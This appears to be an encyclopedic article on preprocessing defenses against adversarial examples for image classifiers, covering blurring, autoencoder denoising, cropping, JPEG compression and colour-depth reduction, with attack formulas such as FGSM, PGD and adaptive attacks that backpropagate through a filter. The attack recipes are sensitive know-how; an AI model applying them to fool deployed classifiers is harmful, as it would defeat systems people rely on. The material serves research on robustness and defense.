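# Input-preprocessing defenses against adversarial examples: blurring, quantization and compression

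## Filtering an image before the classifier sees it

An input-preprocessing defense alters an image before a classifier labels it, to undo small changes that an attacker made to force a wrong label. The attacker's changes are called an adversarial perturbation, and an image that contains them is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that neural networks which label photographs well will mislabel them after changes that people can hardly see. From 2014 researchers tried ordinary image operations as a remedy, such as blurring, rounding the colours, JPEG compression, rebuilding the image from a sample of its pixels, and resizing it at random. Several of these filters did well in their first tests, but attackers who took the filter into account later defeated most of them.

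### Images, losses and gradients

A colour image of h × w pixels is a list of 3hw numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel. Image files usually store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers tend to divide by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Many classifiers for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Such an image x is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions.

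A classifier f takes x and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its label is the class with the highest probability. The loss L(x, y) measures how wrong the output is when the true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to y. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

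An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To choose the change, the attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each intensity in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that intensity increases, and together the entries give the direction of steepest increase. Backpropagation, which is used in training to adjust the weights and lower the loss, can also compute this gradient, so an attacker who has the network can get it with little computation.

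Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the change's direction than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel intensities ranged from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the results, but a network still labelled 51% correctly. Perturbations optimized against particular networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

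### Budgets and threat models

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines x′ as an adversarial example to x if the distance between them is at most some fixed δ, both truly belong to the same class, and the classifier labels x correctly but x′ wrongly. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

Three distances dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out side by side:

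- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however large the difference.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single intensity.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. A common budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, in L∞. Every colour value in the image may then move by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The L∞, L2 and L0 norms rank changes very differently. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, its full range, has size 1 in all three. Changing every colour value by 8/255 in a 224-pixel square image has size only 0.031 in L∞, but about 12 in L2 and 50,176 in L0. Carlini and Wagner treat all three as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to people, and add that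 no distance measures this perfectly.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge matters most for filters. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows both the classifier and the filter, but not the random numbers that a randomized filter will draw at test time. In a gray-box setting, as *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses the term, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights but does not know about the filter. A black-box attacker does not have the model either, and often builds perturbations on a substitute network, which frequently work on the target classifier too.

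Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. A defense can use a fresh random draw as such a key, but not its choice of JPEG over blurring.

Two figures summarize how well a defense works. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the defense's true robustness, because a better attack may lower it.

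### The standard attacks

**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Each intensity rises by exactly ε where the gradient is positive and falls by exactly ε where it is negative. The method is fast but crude. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and the smallest values of ε they tried, starting from 2 on the 0–255 scale, still halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network.

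**Iterated forms.** Kurakin and colleagues also took the same step many times at a small size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no intensity strays more than ε from its original value. With ε = 8 their recipe comes to ten steps of one intensity level each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, follows the same loop:

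xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the clipping step, and the attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

**DeepFool.** FGSM and PGD limit the perturbation to a size chosen in advance, while DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is flat, and a simple formula gives the shortest path to it, which is perpendicular to the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the total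 perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the perturbation's L2 norm averaged 0.19% of the image's. FGSM needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of the images.

**Carlini-Wagner.** This attack also minimizes the perturbation, through general-purpose optimization. In its untargeted L2 form it searches for the x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Z(x′)ᵧ − maxₖ≠ᵧ Z(x′)ₖ, −κ)

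where Z(x′)ₖ is the logit for class k. The second term falls as some wrong class overtakes the true one. A search over c balances the two terms. With κ = 0 the attack gains nothing by going further once the wrong class draws level, while a larger κ pushes the image deeper into the wrong class.

Carlini and Wagner noticed that because their attack found such small perturbations, rounding pixel intensities to the whole numbers a valid image file needs slightly weakened it, so they added a search that restored its strength. Rounding to 256 levels is about the mildest filter there is. DeepFool, and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, leave an image just across a decision boundary, where a slight further change may carry it back. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) likewise argues that adversarial examples in general lie close to decision boundaries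 and so are more sensitive than clean images to small alterations.

### The defended system

Call the filter g. The defended system applies g first and the classifier second, so its output on an image x is f(g(x)). For an image x with true label y and a perturbation δ within the budget, g has to satisfy two demands:

- f(g(x + δ)) = y: the filter undoes the perturbation's effect.
- f(g(x)) = y: clean images remain classifiable.

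Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A filter that does nothing meets the second requirement whenever f already classifies the original image correctly. A filter that turns every image into the same grey square removes every perturbation, but it also removes the image content. A useful filter has to remove what the attacker added and keep what the classifier needs, without information about which is which. It doesn't have to recover x exactly, since any image on the correct side of the decision boundary is enough.

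Filtering appealed to defenders largely for practical reasons. The main alternative, adversarial training, teaches the network on adversarial examples, so the defender must run an attack throughout training. Szegedy and colleagues' version took too much computation for wide use, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, still listed the difficulty of applying adversarial training at ImageNet scale among its limits. A blur or a JPEG encoder runs quickly, is available in any image library, and can be placed in front of an existing network without retraining. Guo and colleagues call such defenses model-agnostic. They add that a filter makes no assumption about which norm the attacker minimizes or how many steps the attack takes.

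### Three early explanations

Whether a filter *should* work depends on why adversarial examples exist, and the early accounts gave different answers.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits but which lie close to every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. If so, nearly any filter should help, because a small displacement in almost any direction would move the image out of its pocket. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange function.

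Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. Adding the perturbation ε · sign(w) to the input of a linear score w·x raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With n = 150,528, m = 0.001 and ε = 8/255, each invisible change adds only about 0.00003, but together they raise the score by 4.7. On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions because any large enough step that points partly along the gradient works. Random noise fails because on average it points neither along the gradient nor against it.

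This makes filtering harder, because a small random change no longer helps and g must cancel the perturbation itself. A blur is a linear operation G that replaces each intensity with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the defended score is w·(Gx) = (Gᵀw)·x. This is another linear classifier, with weights Gᵀw, and the attacker can move its score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those weights. Averaging never increases this sum and often reduces it, so a blur can weaken the attack. But the sum reaches zero only if the score no longer depends on the image at all.

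Real networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the linear theory's basic assumption. But Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. A function can have many small bends and still be nearly linear overall, so the linear theory probably holds as an approximation.

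The third account starts from the fact that natural images fill only a thin sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. The network is trained only on images from this sheet, and an attacker pushes images off it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, 2021) later proposed a geometric explanation: during training, the decision boundary first settles close to the sheet and then forms shallow dimples around the training images, so a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. On this view, a filter should move an image back to the nearest natural-looking one. *PixelDefend* (Song and colleagues, 2017) did this with a trained model of image probabilities and called it purification. Smoothing would be a simple but crude approximation, provided that perturbations are rougher than natural images, but later work on spatial frequencies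 cast doubt on that assumption.

Even a filter that perfectly returned every image to the manifold of natural images would miss the adversarial examples that already lie on it. Stutz and colleagues found such examples in 2019, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) find no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They propose that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so disturbing one feature disturbs others. If that is right, the weakness lies in how the network represents features, and a perturbation may not look like noise that a filter could detect.

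### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack targets the classifier f alone, while an adaptive attack targets f(g(x)), the classifier applied to the output of the filter g. An example with a two-pixel image shows how much their results can differ. The classifier labels the image "light" when 3a − b exceeds 1, where a and b are the pixel values, and "dark" otherwise. The filter replaces both pixels with their average, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.03, slightly under 8/255.

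The clean image has a = b = 0.52. Its score is 1.04, so the label is "light", and the filter leaves the image unchanged. Because the weights are 3 and −1, the static attacker lowers a to 0.49 and raises b to 0.55. Without the filter, the score drops to 0.92 and the label flips. With the filter, both pixels return to 0.52 and the score returns to 1.04, so the defense removes the attack completely.

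The adaptive attacker works out that the score after averaging is a + b, and lowers both pixels to 0.49. Averaging leaves this change intact, so the score is 0.98 and the classifier outputs "dark". On a test set of images like this one, the defense has a robust accuracy of 100% against the static attack and 0% against the adaptive one, at the same budget. The adaptive attacker also uses FGSM, but with the gradient of the whole system instead of the gradient of f. Rounding and similar filters have no useful gradient, which delayed this kind of attack until researchers found substitutes for it.

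Researchers were slow to test defenses against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defenses were tested this way in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The first papers on filtering therefore mostly report how well a filter removes a perturbation that nobody designed to survive it.

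## 2014 to 2016: blurring, denoising and JPEG compression

The first tests of filters came about a year after the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried added noise, blurring and denoising networks on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. They initially assumed that a network's "blind spots" were small and localized, like the "pockets" Szegedy and colleagues had proposed, so a little extra corruption might move an input out of them.

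### Blurring handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio attacked four networks: two ordinary fully connected ones, one with an autoencoder as its first stage, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. For each image x, they searched for a perturbation r that minimizes c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l), where l is a wrong label and the constant c sets the weight of the perturbation's size relative to the loss L. They tuned c for each network to make the perturbations as small as possible while fooling it at least 99% of the time.

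In a Gaussian blur, the averaging weights fall off with distance along a bell curve. The kernel size is the width in pixels of the area averaged. MNIST images are only 28 pixels wide, so a kernel of size 11 spans about two fifths of the picture. The error rates came out as follows:

| Network | Clean, no blur | Clean, size 5 | Clean, size 11 | Attacked, no blur | Attacked, size 5 | Attacked, size 11 |
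|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 1.8% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.5% | 62.8% |
| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 1.6% | 2.5% | 14.8% | 99.9% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0% | 3.2% | 16.6% | 99.6% | 68.3% | 78.8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 53.8% | 43.8% |

With the wide blur, the convolutional network classified more than half of the adversarial images correctly, but it made roughly four times as many mistakes on clean ones. The other three networks did worse with the wide blur than with the narrow one on both adversarial and clean images, presumably because it blurred the digits too much.

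Random noise helped less. Gu and Rigazio added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the convolutional network's input and hidden layers and averaged the predictions over 20 runs. This recovered a little over 35% of the adversarial images, with a similar loss of accuracy on clean ones. They concluded that the blind spots are fairly large and continuous regions, which counts against their initial idea.

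Gu and Rigazio also inferred from the blur results that adversarial noise lies mostly in high spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency describes how quickly intensities alternate across an image, so a smooth sky is low-frequency and a fine checkerboard is high-frequency. Blurring suppresses high frequencies and leaves low ones mostly intact. The inference is indirect because they did not measure the perturbations' frequencies. Their noise experiment also rescued a third of the images without suppressing any frequency, so blurring may have worked partly by disturbing perturbations that were barely large enough to work.

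### Denoising with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. Gu and Rigazio trained one to turn adversarial MNIST images back into the originals, using layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units (an MNIST image has 784 pixels). They also trained it to return clean images unchanged, so that it would do little harm when there was no attack.

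Autoencoders worked far better than blurring. One trained on adversarial examples made for the convolutional network cut that network's error on new adversarial images from 100% to 2.6%, with an error of 1.1% on clean images. An autoencoder trained on perturbations for one network also worked against perturbations made for another, with error rates of at most 9.2%. Even a denoising autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise reduced the errors to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

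Gu and Rigazio then ran the same attack on the autoencoder and classifier together, treating them as one longer neural network. An attacker who took the defense into account could fool the defended system with less distortion than the classifier alone. The average distortion needed to fool the convolutional network dropped from 0.095 without the autoencoder to 0.038 with it. For the other three networks, it dropped from 0.084–0.098 to 0.043–0.051.

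(Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, as Szegedy and colleagues defined it. Gu and Rigazio's printed formula omits the square root, but their values are of the same size as the earlier ones. On the 0–255 scale, 0.095 is about 24 levels and 0.038 about 10.)

They suggested that the autoencoder added blind spots of its own because it was trained without regard to the classification task. It learned to make its output resemble the original on average across the pixels, which doesn't ensure that the classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes in an unusual direction.

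The way the attack works is general. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_zL(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

where J_g(x) is the matrix of the filter's derivatives, showing how each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and carries it back through the filter. Gu and Rigazio said as much in 2014: for any preprocessing, "it is always possible to backpropagate the error signal through the additional functions". They named Gaussian blurring and autoencoders as examples. That is an adaptive attack on a preprocessing defense, described and carried out years before such tests became common.

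JPEG compression includes a rounding step whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so "always" was a slight overstatement. From 2017, attackers got around this step with differentiable approximations of JPEG. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) explains that an attacker who passes gradients through both the model and the compression can produce perturbations that survive it.

Gu and Rigazio's own remedy, the Deep Contractive Network, adds a training penalty on how strongly each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. It raised the distortion needed to fool the convolutional network from 0.095 to 0.106, but also raised the error on clean inputs from 0.9% to 1.2%. The gain was small, but unlike the autoencoder's, it held up when the attack targeted the whole system. Goodfellow and colleagues described this work as among the "first steps" towards resistant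 models, and noted that no model had yet combined resistance with state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs.

### Cropping as a filter

Unlike MNIST digits, which are centred and all about the same size, objects in photographs vary in position and size. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) used this difference on ImageNet in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. Their filter, called foveation, keeps one region of the image and discards the rest before classification.

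If the network is approximately linear for small changes around the image, its score for a cropped adversarial image is the score for the cropped object plus a separate contribution from the cropped perturbation. Training has taught the network to recognize objects at many positions and sizes, so cropping barely lowers the first term. But the perturbation's values match the network's weights at particular pixels, and after cropping and rescaling they no longer line up. Luo and colleagues reported that cropping almost restored the accuracy the networks had without an attack.

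They also tested perturbations computed for a specific crop, and accuracy still recovered because the defender could switch to a different one. This assumes that the defender chooses the crop after the attacker has computed the perturbation, and that the attacker prepared for only one crop. An attacker could instead look for a perturbation that works across many crops.

### How JPEG compression changes an image

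JPEG is a more intricate filter than a blur or a crop. It discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, and an adversarial perturbation is by design something people are unlikely to notice. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published the standard in 1992. The lossy part of the usual procedure has five steps:

1. **Colour conversion.** The encoder turns red, green and blue into one luminance value (brightness) and two chrominance values (colour) for each pixel. It commonly halves the resolution of the chrominance in both directions, since people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour.
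2. **Blocks.** It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and subtracts 128 from each value, so that they centre on zero.
3. **Cosine transform.** It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform block to a fine checkerboard-like pattern.
4. **Division by a table.** It divides each of the 64 coefficients by its own step size from a quantization table. The steps are generally larger for higher frequencies.
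5. **Rounding.** It rounds each result to the nearest whole number. A decoder later multiplies these numbers by the step sizes and reverses the transform.

The coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, each running from 0 to 7, is

S(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ s(x,y) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where s(x,y) is the shifted value at position (x,y), C(0) = 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other frequencies. Apart from small numerical errors, the cosine transform loses nothing. The information disappears in the rounding, and in the reduced colour resolution.

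The quality setting controls the step sizes. Lane's *jcparam.c* (1998), part of the Independent JPEG Group's widely used software, starts from a table of luminance steps, with 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the highest frequency. At a quality Q of 50 or more, it scales the whole table by (200 − 2Q)%. At the default quality of 75, this halves the entries, which gives steps of 8 and 50 after rounding. The chrominance table is coarser, with 51 of its 64 entries at 99, or 50 at quality 75.

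#### A worked example

If every pixel in a block has a luminance of 128, subtracting 128 makes all 64 values zero, so all the DCT coefficients are zero too.

An attacker now adds a checkerboard, raising half the pixels by 3 levels and lowering the other half by 3. The coefficient for the highest frequency becomes ¼ × 3 × 5.126² ≈ 19.7, where 5.126 is the sum of the absolute values of the eight cosines along one side of the block. Dividing by the step of 50 gives 0.39, which rounds to 0. The checkerboard's other coefficients are at most 7 and also round to 0, so the decoder removes the perturbation and returns a flat block of 128.

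If the attacker instead raises every pixel by one level, the coefficient for the uniform pattern is 64 ÷ 8 = 8. Dividing by the quantization step, which is also 8, gives exactly 1. The decoder multiplies by 8 again and returns a block of 129, so this 1-level perturbation survives JPEG compression even though the 3-level one was removed.

Rounding can also make a perturbation larger. A checkerboard of 4 levels gives a top coefficient of 26.3, which rounds up to 50 because it is just over half the step of 50. After decoding, this part of the pattern is nearly twice as strong as the attacker made it. In a textured block, the clean image might have a coefficient of 20 at the highest frequency, which JPEG rounds to 0. A perturbation of 20 raises the coefficient to 40, which rounds to 50, so a difference of 20 before compression becomes 50 afterward. JPEG reliably removes small high-frequency perturbations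 only where the image itself has little high-frequency content.

Measurements also show that JPEG compression preserves low frequencies better than high ones. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a study of perturbations that people add to their own photographs to prevent deepfakes, reports that the coefficient for the uniform component kept about 95% or more of its magnitude at every quality tested. At quality 50, the coefficients for the highest frequencies kept only 15–20%.

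Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that attacks applied directly to an image's compressed representation were much more effective than pixel attacks with the same nominal budget. They attribute this to compression discarding information, which brings images closer to the classifier's decision boundaries.

### JPEG against one-step attacks

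Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, started from the manifold account of adversarial examples, but nobody knows how to describe the set of natural images exactly. ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so they proposed using a larger set that contains the natural images. This set, which they called the "JPG subspace", consists of all the images that JPEG can produce. A perturbation will almost certainly push an image out of the set, and compressing the image again returns it to the set.

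The "subspace" is a loose analogy. JPEG's possible outputs form a grid of separate points, because each coefficient must be a multiple of its quantization step. Dziugaite and colleagues also rescaled and cropped every photograph before attacking it, which misaligned the original 8 × 8 blocks, so even their clean images were no longer exact JPEG outputs. Some adversarial examples may lie inside the set of JPEG outputs, as some may lie on the manifold.

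They tested a pretrained OverFeat network on the ImageNet validation images. They attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at ε = 1, 5 and 10 on the 0–255 scale, then compressed the attacked images as JPEGs at quality 75. The network classified 58% of the unattacked images correctly.

| Perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 23% | 48% |
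| ε = 5 | 11% | 26% |
| ε = 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression recovered 25 of the 35 points lost to the attack at ε = 1, and 8 of 49 at ε = 10. In one successful case, OverFeat correctly classified a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, with a probability of 0.99. After a perturbation of one level per colour value, it classified the picture as "rock crab" with a probability of 0.93. JPEG compression restored the label "agama", with a probability of 0.96.

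Some of the remaining 10-point gap at ε = 1 may come from damage done by JPEG itself rather than from perturbations that survived compression. Dziugaite and colleagues report that JPEG also lowers the network's confidence on clean images, but they don't report its accuracy on clean images after compression.

#### The shuffled-noise control

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped as much as JPEG did. They took the change that JPEG makes to an adversarial image, JPG(x′) − x′, shuffled its values at random among the pixels, and added the result to x′. This "JPG noise" contains the same values as the real change, so it has the same size in any norm, but they are arranged at random.

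At ε = 1 accuracy fell to 7%, below the 23% for unfiltered adversarial images. So JPEG's benefit depends on where it changes the image, and an arbitrary change of the same size doesn't undo the attack. This agrees with Gu and Rigazio's conclusion that blind spots are large.

The control shows that the arrangement of JPEG's changes matters, but not that those changes cancel the perturbation in particular. JPEG's own errors tend to fall on edges and texture, and shuffling spreads them over smooth areas as well, where they may do more harm to classification. The shuffled noise probably did damage of its own, since adding it gave worse results than doing nothing.

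#### Why the size of the perturbation matters

Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why compression reverses small perturbations. The step sizes offer a partial explanation. The cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, so if FGSM changes the luminance of every pixel by ε, the root-mean-square change in the coefficients is also ε. (In a colour image it is at most ε, because luminance is an average of the three colours.) At quality 75 the luminance steps run from 5 to 61, so by this calculation a typical change at ε = 1 is well under half the smallest step, and rounding removes most of the perturbation wherever the image is smooth. At ε = 10 a typical change exceeds half the step for many of the lower frequencies, and much of the perturbation remains.

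They also suggested applying the cosine transform to adversarial images to see whether the perturbations lie in directions that JPEG discards. *Feature Distillation* (2018) later measured the coefficients of perturbations and found them spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. Standard JPEG changes low frequencies little, so this suggests that it leaves much of a perturbation in place. Lowering the quality removes more but also reduces accuracy on clean images. In the same study, FGSM at quality 50 still had a 62% success rate on MobileNet, a small image classifier, and the model's clean accuracy fell by about 8%.

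*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) still treated JPEG as a projection, proposing it as a regular preprocessing step that would return perturbed images to the manifold of natural ones. It found compression especially effective against DeepFool and attributed this to DeepFool's perturbations being as small as possible.

### Destruction rates and the camera test

Kurakin and colleagues studied filtering from the attacker's side, asking whether adversarial perturbations would survive being captured by a camera. A robot or phone gets its images through a camera, so an attacker can't set the pixel values directly, and the camera acts as a filter even though nobody designed it as a defense.

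To measure this they defined the destruction rate: among the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the share that it classifies correctly again once a transformation T has been applied. In symbols,

d = Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)] · C(T(Aₖ)) ÷ Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)]

where Xₖ is a clean image, Aₖ its adversarial version, and C equals 1 if the network labels its input correctly and 0 otherwise. If a network gets 800 of 1,000 clean images right, an attack flips 600 of those, and a blur then restores 150, the destruction rate is 150 ÷ 600, or 25%.

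The destruction rate doesn't count the errors a transformation introduces. An image that the network labelled correctly both before and after the attack, but mislabels after the blur, appears in neither sum. Clean images that the network mislabels only after blurring aren't counted either. A useful filter therefore needs both a high destruction rate and few new errors on images the network would otherwise label correctly.

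#### Printing and photographing

For the physical test, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld Nexus 5X phone. They used ordinary indoor light and did not fix the angle or distance. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the images, which then went to the Inception v3 classifier. Each condition used at most 102 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

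They compared FGSM with two iterative attacks. The basic one repeats small FGSM steps. The other, the least-likely-class method, takes similar steps towards the label that the network considered least probable for the clean image, which forces gross errors such as calling a dog an aeroplane. For randomly chosen images, these were the destruction rates:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
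|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

For FGSM at ε = 16, the network correctly classified 36.3% of the digital adversarial images and 36.4% of their photographs. Photographing the images undid one successful attack in eight, but it evidently also caused the network to misclassify about as many images that it had classified correctly despite the attack.

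Kurakin and colleagues applied blur, compression and lighting changes digitally to 1,000 images at ε = 16, one at a time, to separate their effects. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% of the examples from the iterative attacks. FGSM examples were again the hardest to destroy, and no transformation destroyed every adversarial example.

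#### Why iterative perturbations break more easily

FGSM takes a single step in a crude direction and relies on the size of the perturbation, so a slight disturbance leaves most of its effect intact. An iterative attack corrects its direction at each step as the network's gradient changes. Its final perturbation is finer, doesn't always use the whole budget, and depends on the exact values of many pixels together. Kurakin and colleagues call these dependencies subtle "co-adaptations", and blurring or photographing the image easily disrupts them.

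A second set of photographs supports this explanation. Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network had classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its top label. For FGSM at ε = 16, the destruction rate was lower for these images than for random ones (5.1% against 12.5%). For the basic iterative attack it was higher (60.0% against 40.4%), although one would expect confident errors to be the most robust. The iterative attack seems to have reached its high confidence through details that the camera then lost.

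Which attack does more damage therefore depends on whether there is a filter. At ε = 16 on the digital images, the least-likely-class attack left the network with 1.0% accuracy, and FGSM left it with 36.3%. On the photographs, the accuracies were 60.0% and 36.4%. A defender who tests a filter only against the attack that does the most damage to the bare classifier may choose the one that the filter handles best. Kurakin and colleagues also did not adapt their perturbations to the camera. They described their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and expected attacks that modelled the camera to do better.

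### "An academic curiosity"

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) ran similar experiments in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* and reached a much more confident conclusion. They printed an MNIST digit, scanned it back in, and found that this shifted it by about a pixel, added some noise, blurred it slightly and changed its scale a little. They then applied these distortions digitally to 10,000 FGSM examples, all of which had fooled their network, and measured how many the network now classified correctly.

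Noise alone restored 28% and blurring 59%. Cropping the image by one pixel and resizing it restored 78%, and averaging the predictions over five such crops restored 91%. Binarization, which turns every pixel fully black or fully white, worked best. It let the network classify 99.2% of the adversarial images correctly, about the same as for clean ones. Graese and colleagues wrote that for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

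Two features of the experiment favoured the filters. The attack had raised ε only until each image was misclassified, so every example was just across a decision boundary. MNIST also suits binarization unusually well, because nearly all its pixels are black or white. A perturbation of 0.2 changes a pixel by 51 levels out of 255, which is easy to see but too little to push a black or white pixel past a threshold near the middle. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so binarizing them would destroy much of the information a classifier needs.

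Their argument was weaker for photographs and road signs. The combined distortions restored 63% of 15,000 FGSM examples made for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. They also calculated that a car filming a sign at 30 frames a second, and classifying each adversarial frame correctly 90% of the time, would have about a one in a million chance of misclassifying half the frames. (Their formula gives about one in six million.) But they treated the frames as independent. Successive frames show the same sign with the same perturbation, so a perturbation that fools the network in one frame is likely to fool it in the next.

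Graese and colleagues acknowledged that the protection comes from printing, scanning and photographing, so an attacker who submits a digital file avoids it. Their examples were someone trying to get a picture past an image filter and someone changing the amount on a cheque deposited into their own account.

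## 2017: fewer colour levels and median filtering

Graese and colleagues had found that binarization cleaned up handwritten digits very well, but turning every pixel black or white would ruin a photograph. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) made the number of colour levels adjustable and tried the filter on colour images, along with two filters that smooth an image. They also proposed a detection system that runs the classifier with and without the filter and rejects the image if the two outputs differ too much.

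Xu and colleagues started from the idea that the input space is needlessly large, which gives an attacker extra room to search for perturbations. An ordinary colour image stores 8 bits for each of red, green and blue, which allows about 16.8 million colours per pixel. People need far fewer to recognize an object, and they can hardly tell an image with 4 bits per colour from the original. Xu and colleagues used the term "squeezers" for filters that reduce the attacker's room by merging many slightly different images into one.

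Counting possible images adds little to the argument, though. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image with 4 bits per colour can still take 2^12,288 forms, and the attacker needs only one that works. It matters more which nearby images a filter turns into the same image, and rounding and smoothing differ a lot in this respect.

### Rounding the colours

Bit-depth reduction stores each intensity with i bits instead of 8. For intensities between 0 and 1, the filter is

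g(x) = round(x · (2^i − 1)) ÷ (2^i − 1)

With i = 1, every intensity becomes 0 or 1, depending on which side of 0.5 it lies. With i = 4, there are 16 levels, spaced 1/15 apart. Guo and colleagues tested the same filter on ImageNet later in 2017.

Most MNIST pixels have values below 0.2 or above 0.8. A perturbation of 0.3, a common L∞ budget for that dataset, can't move these pixels across the 1-bit cutoff.

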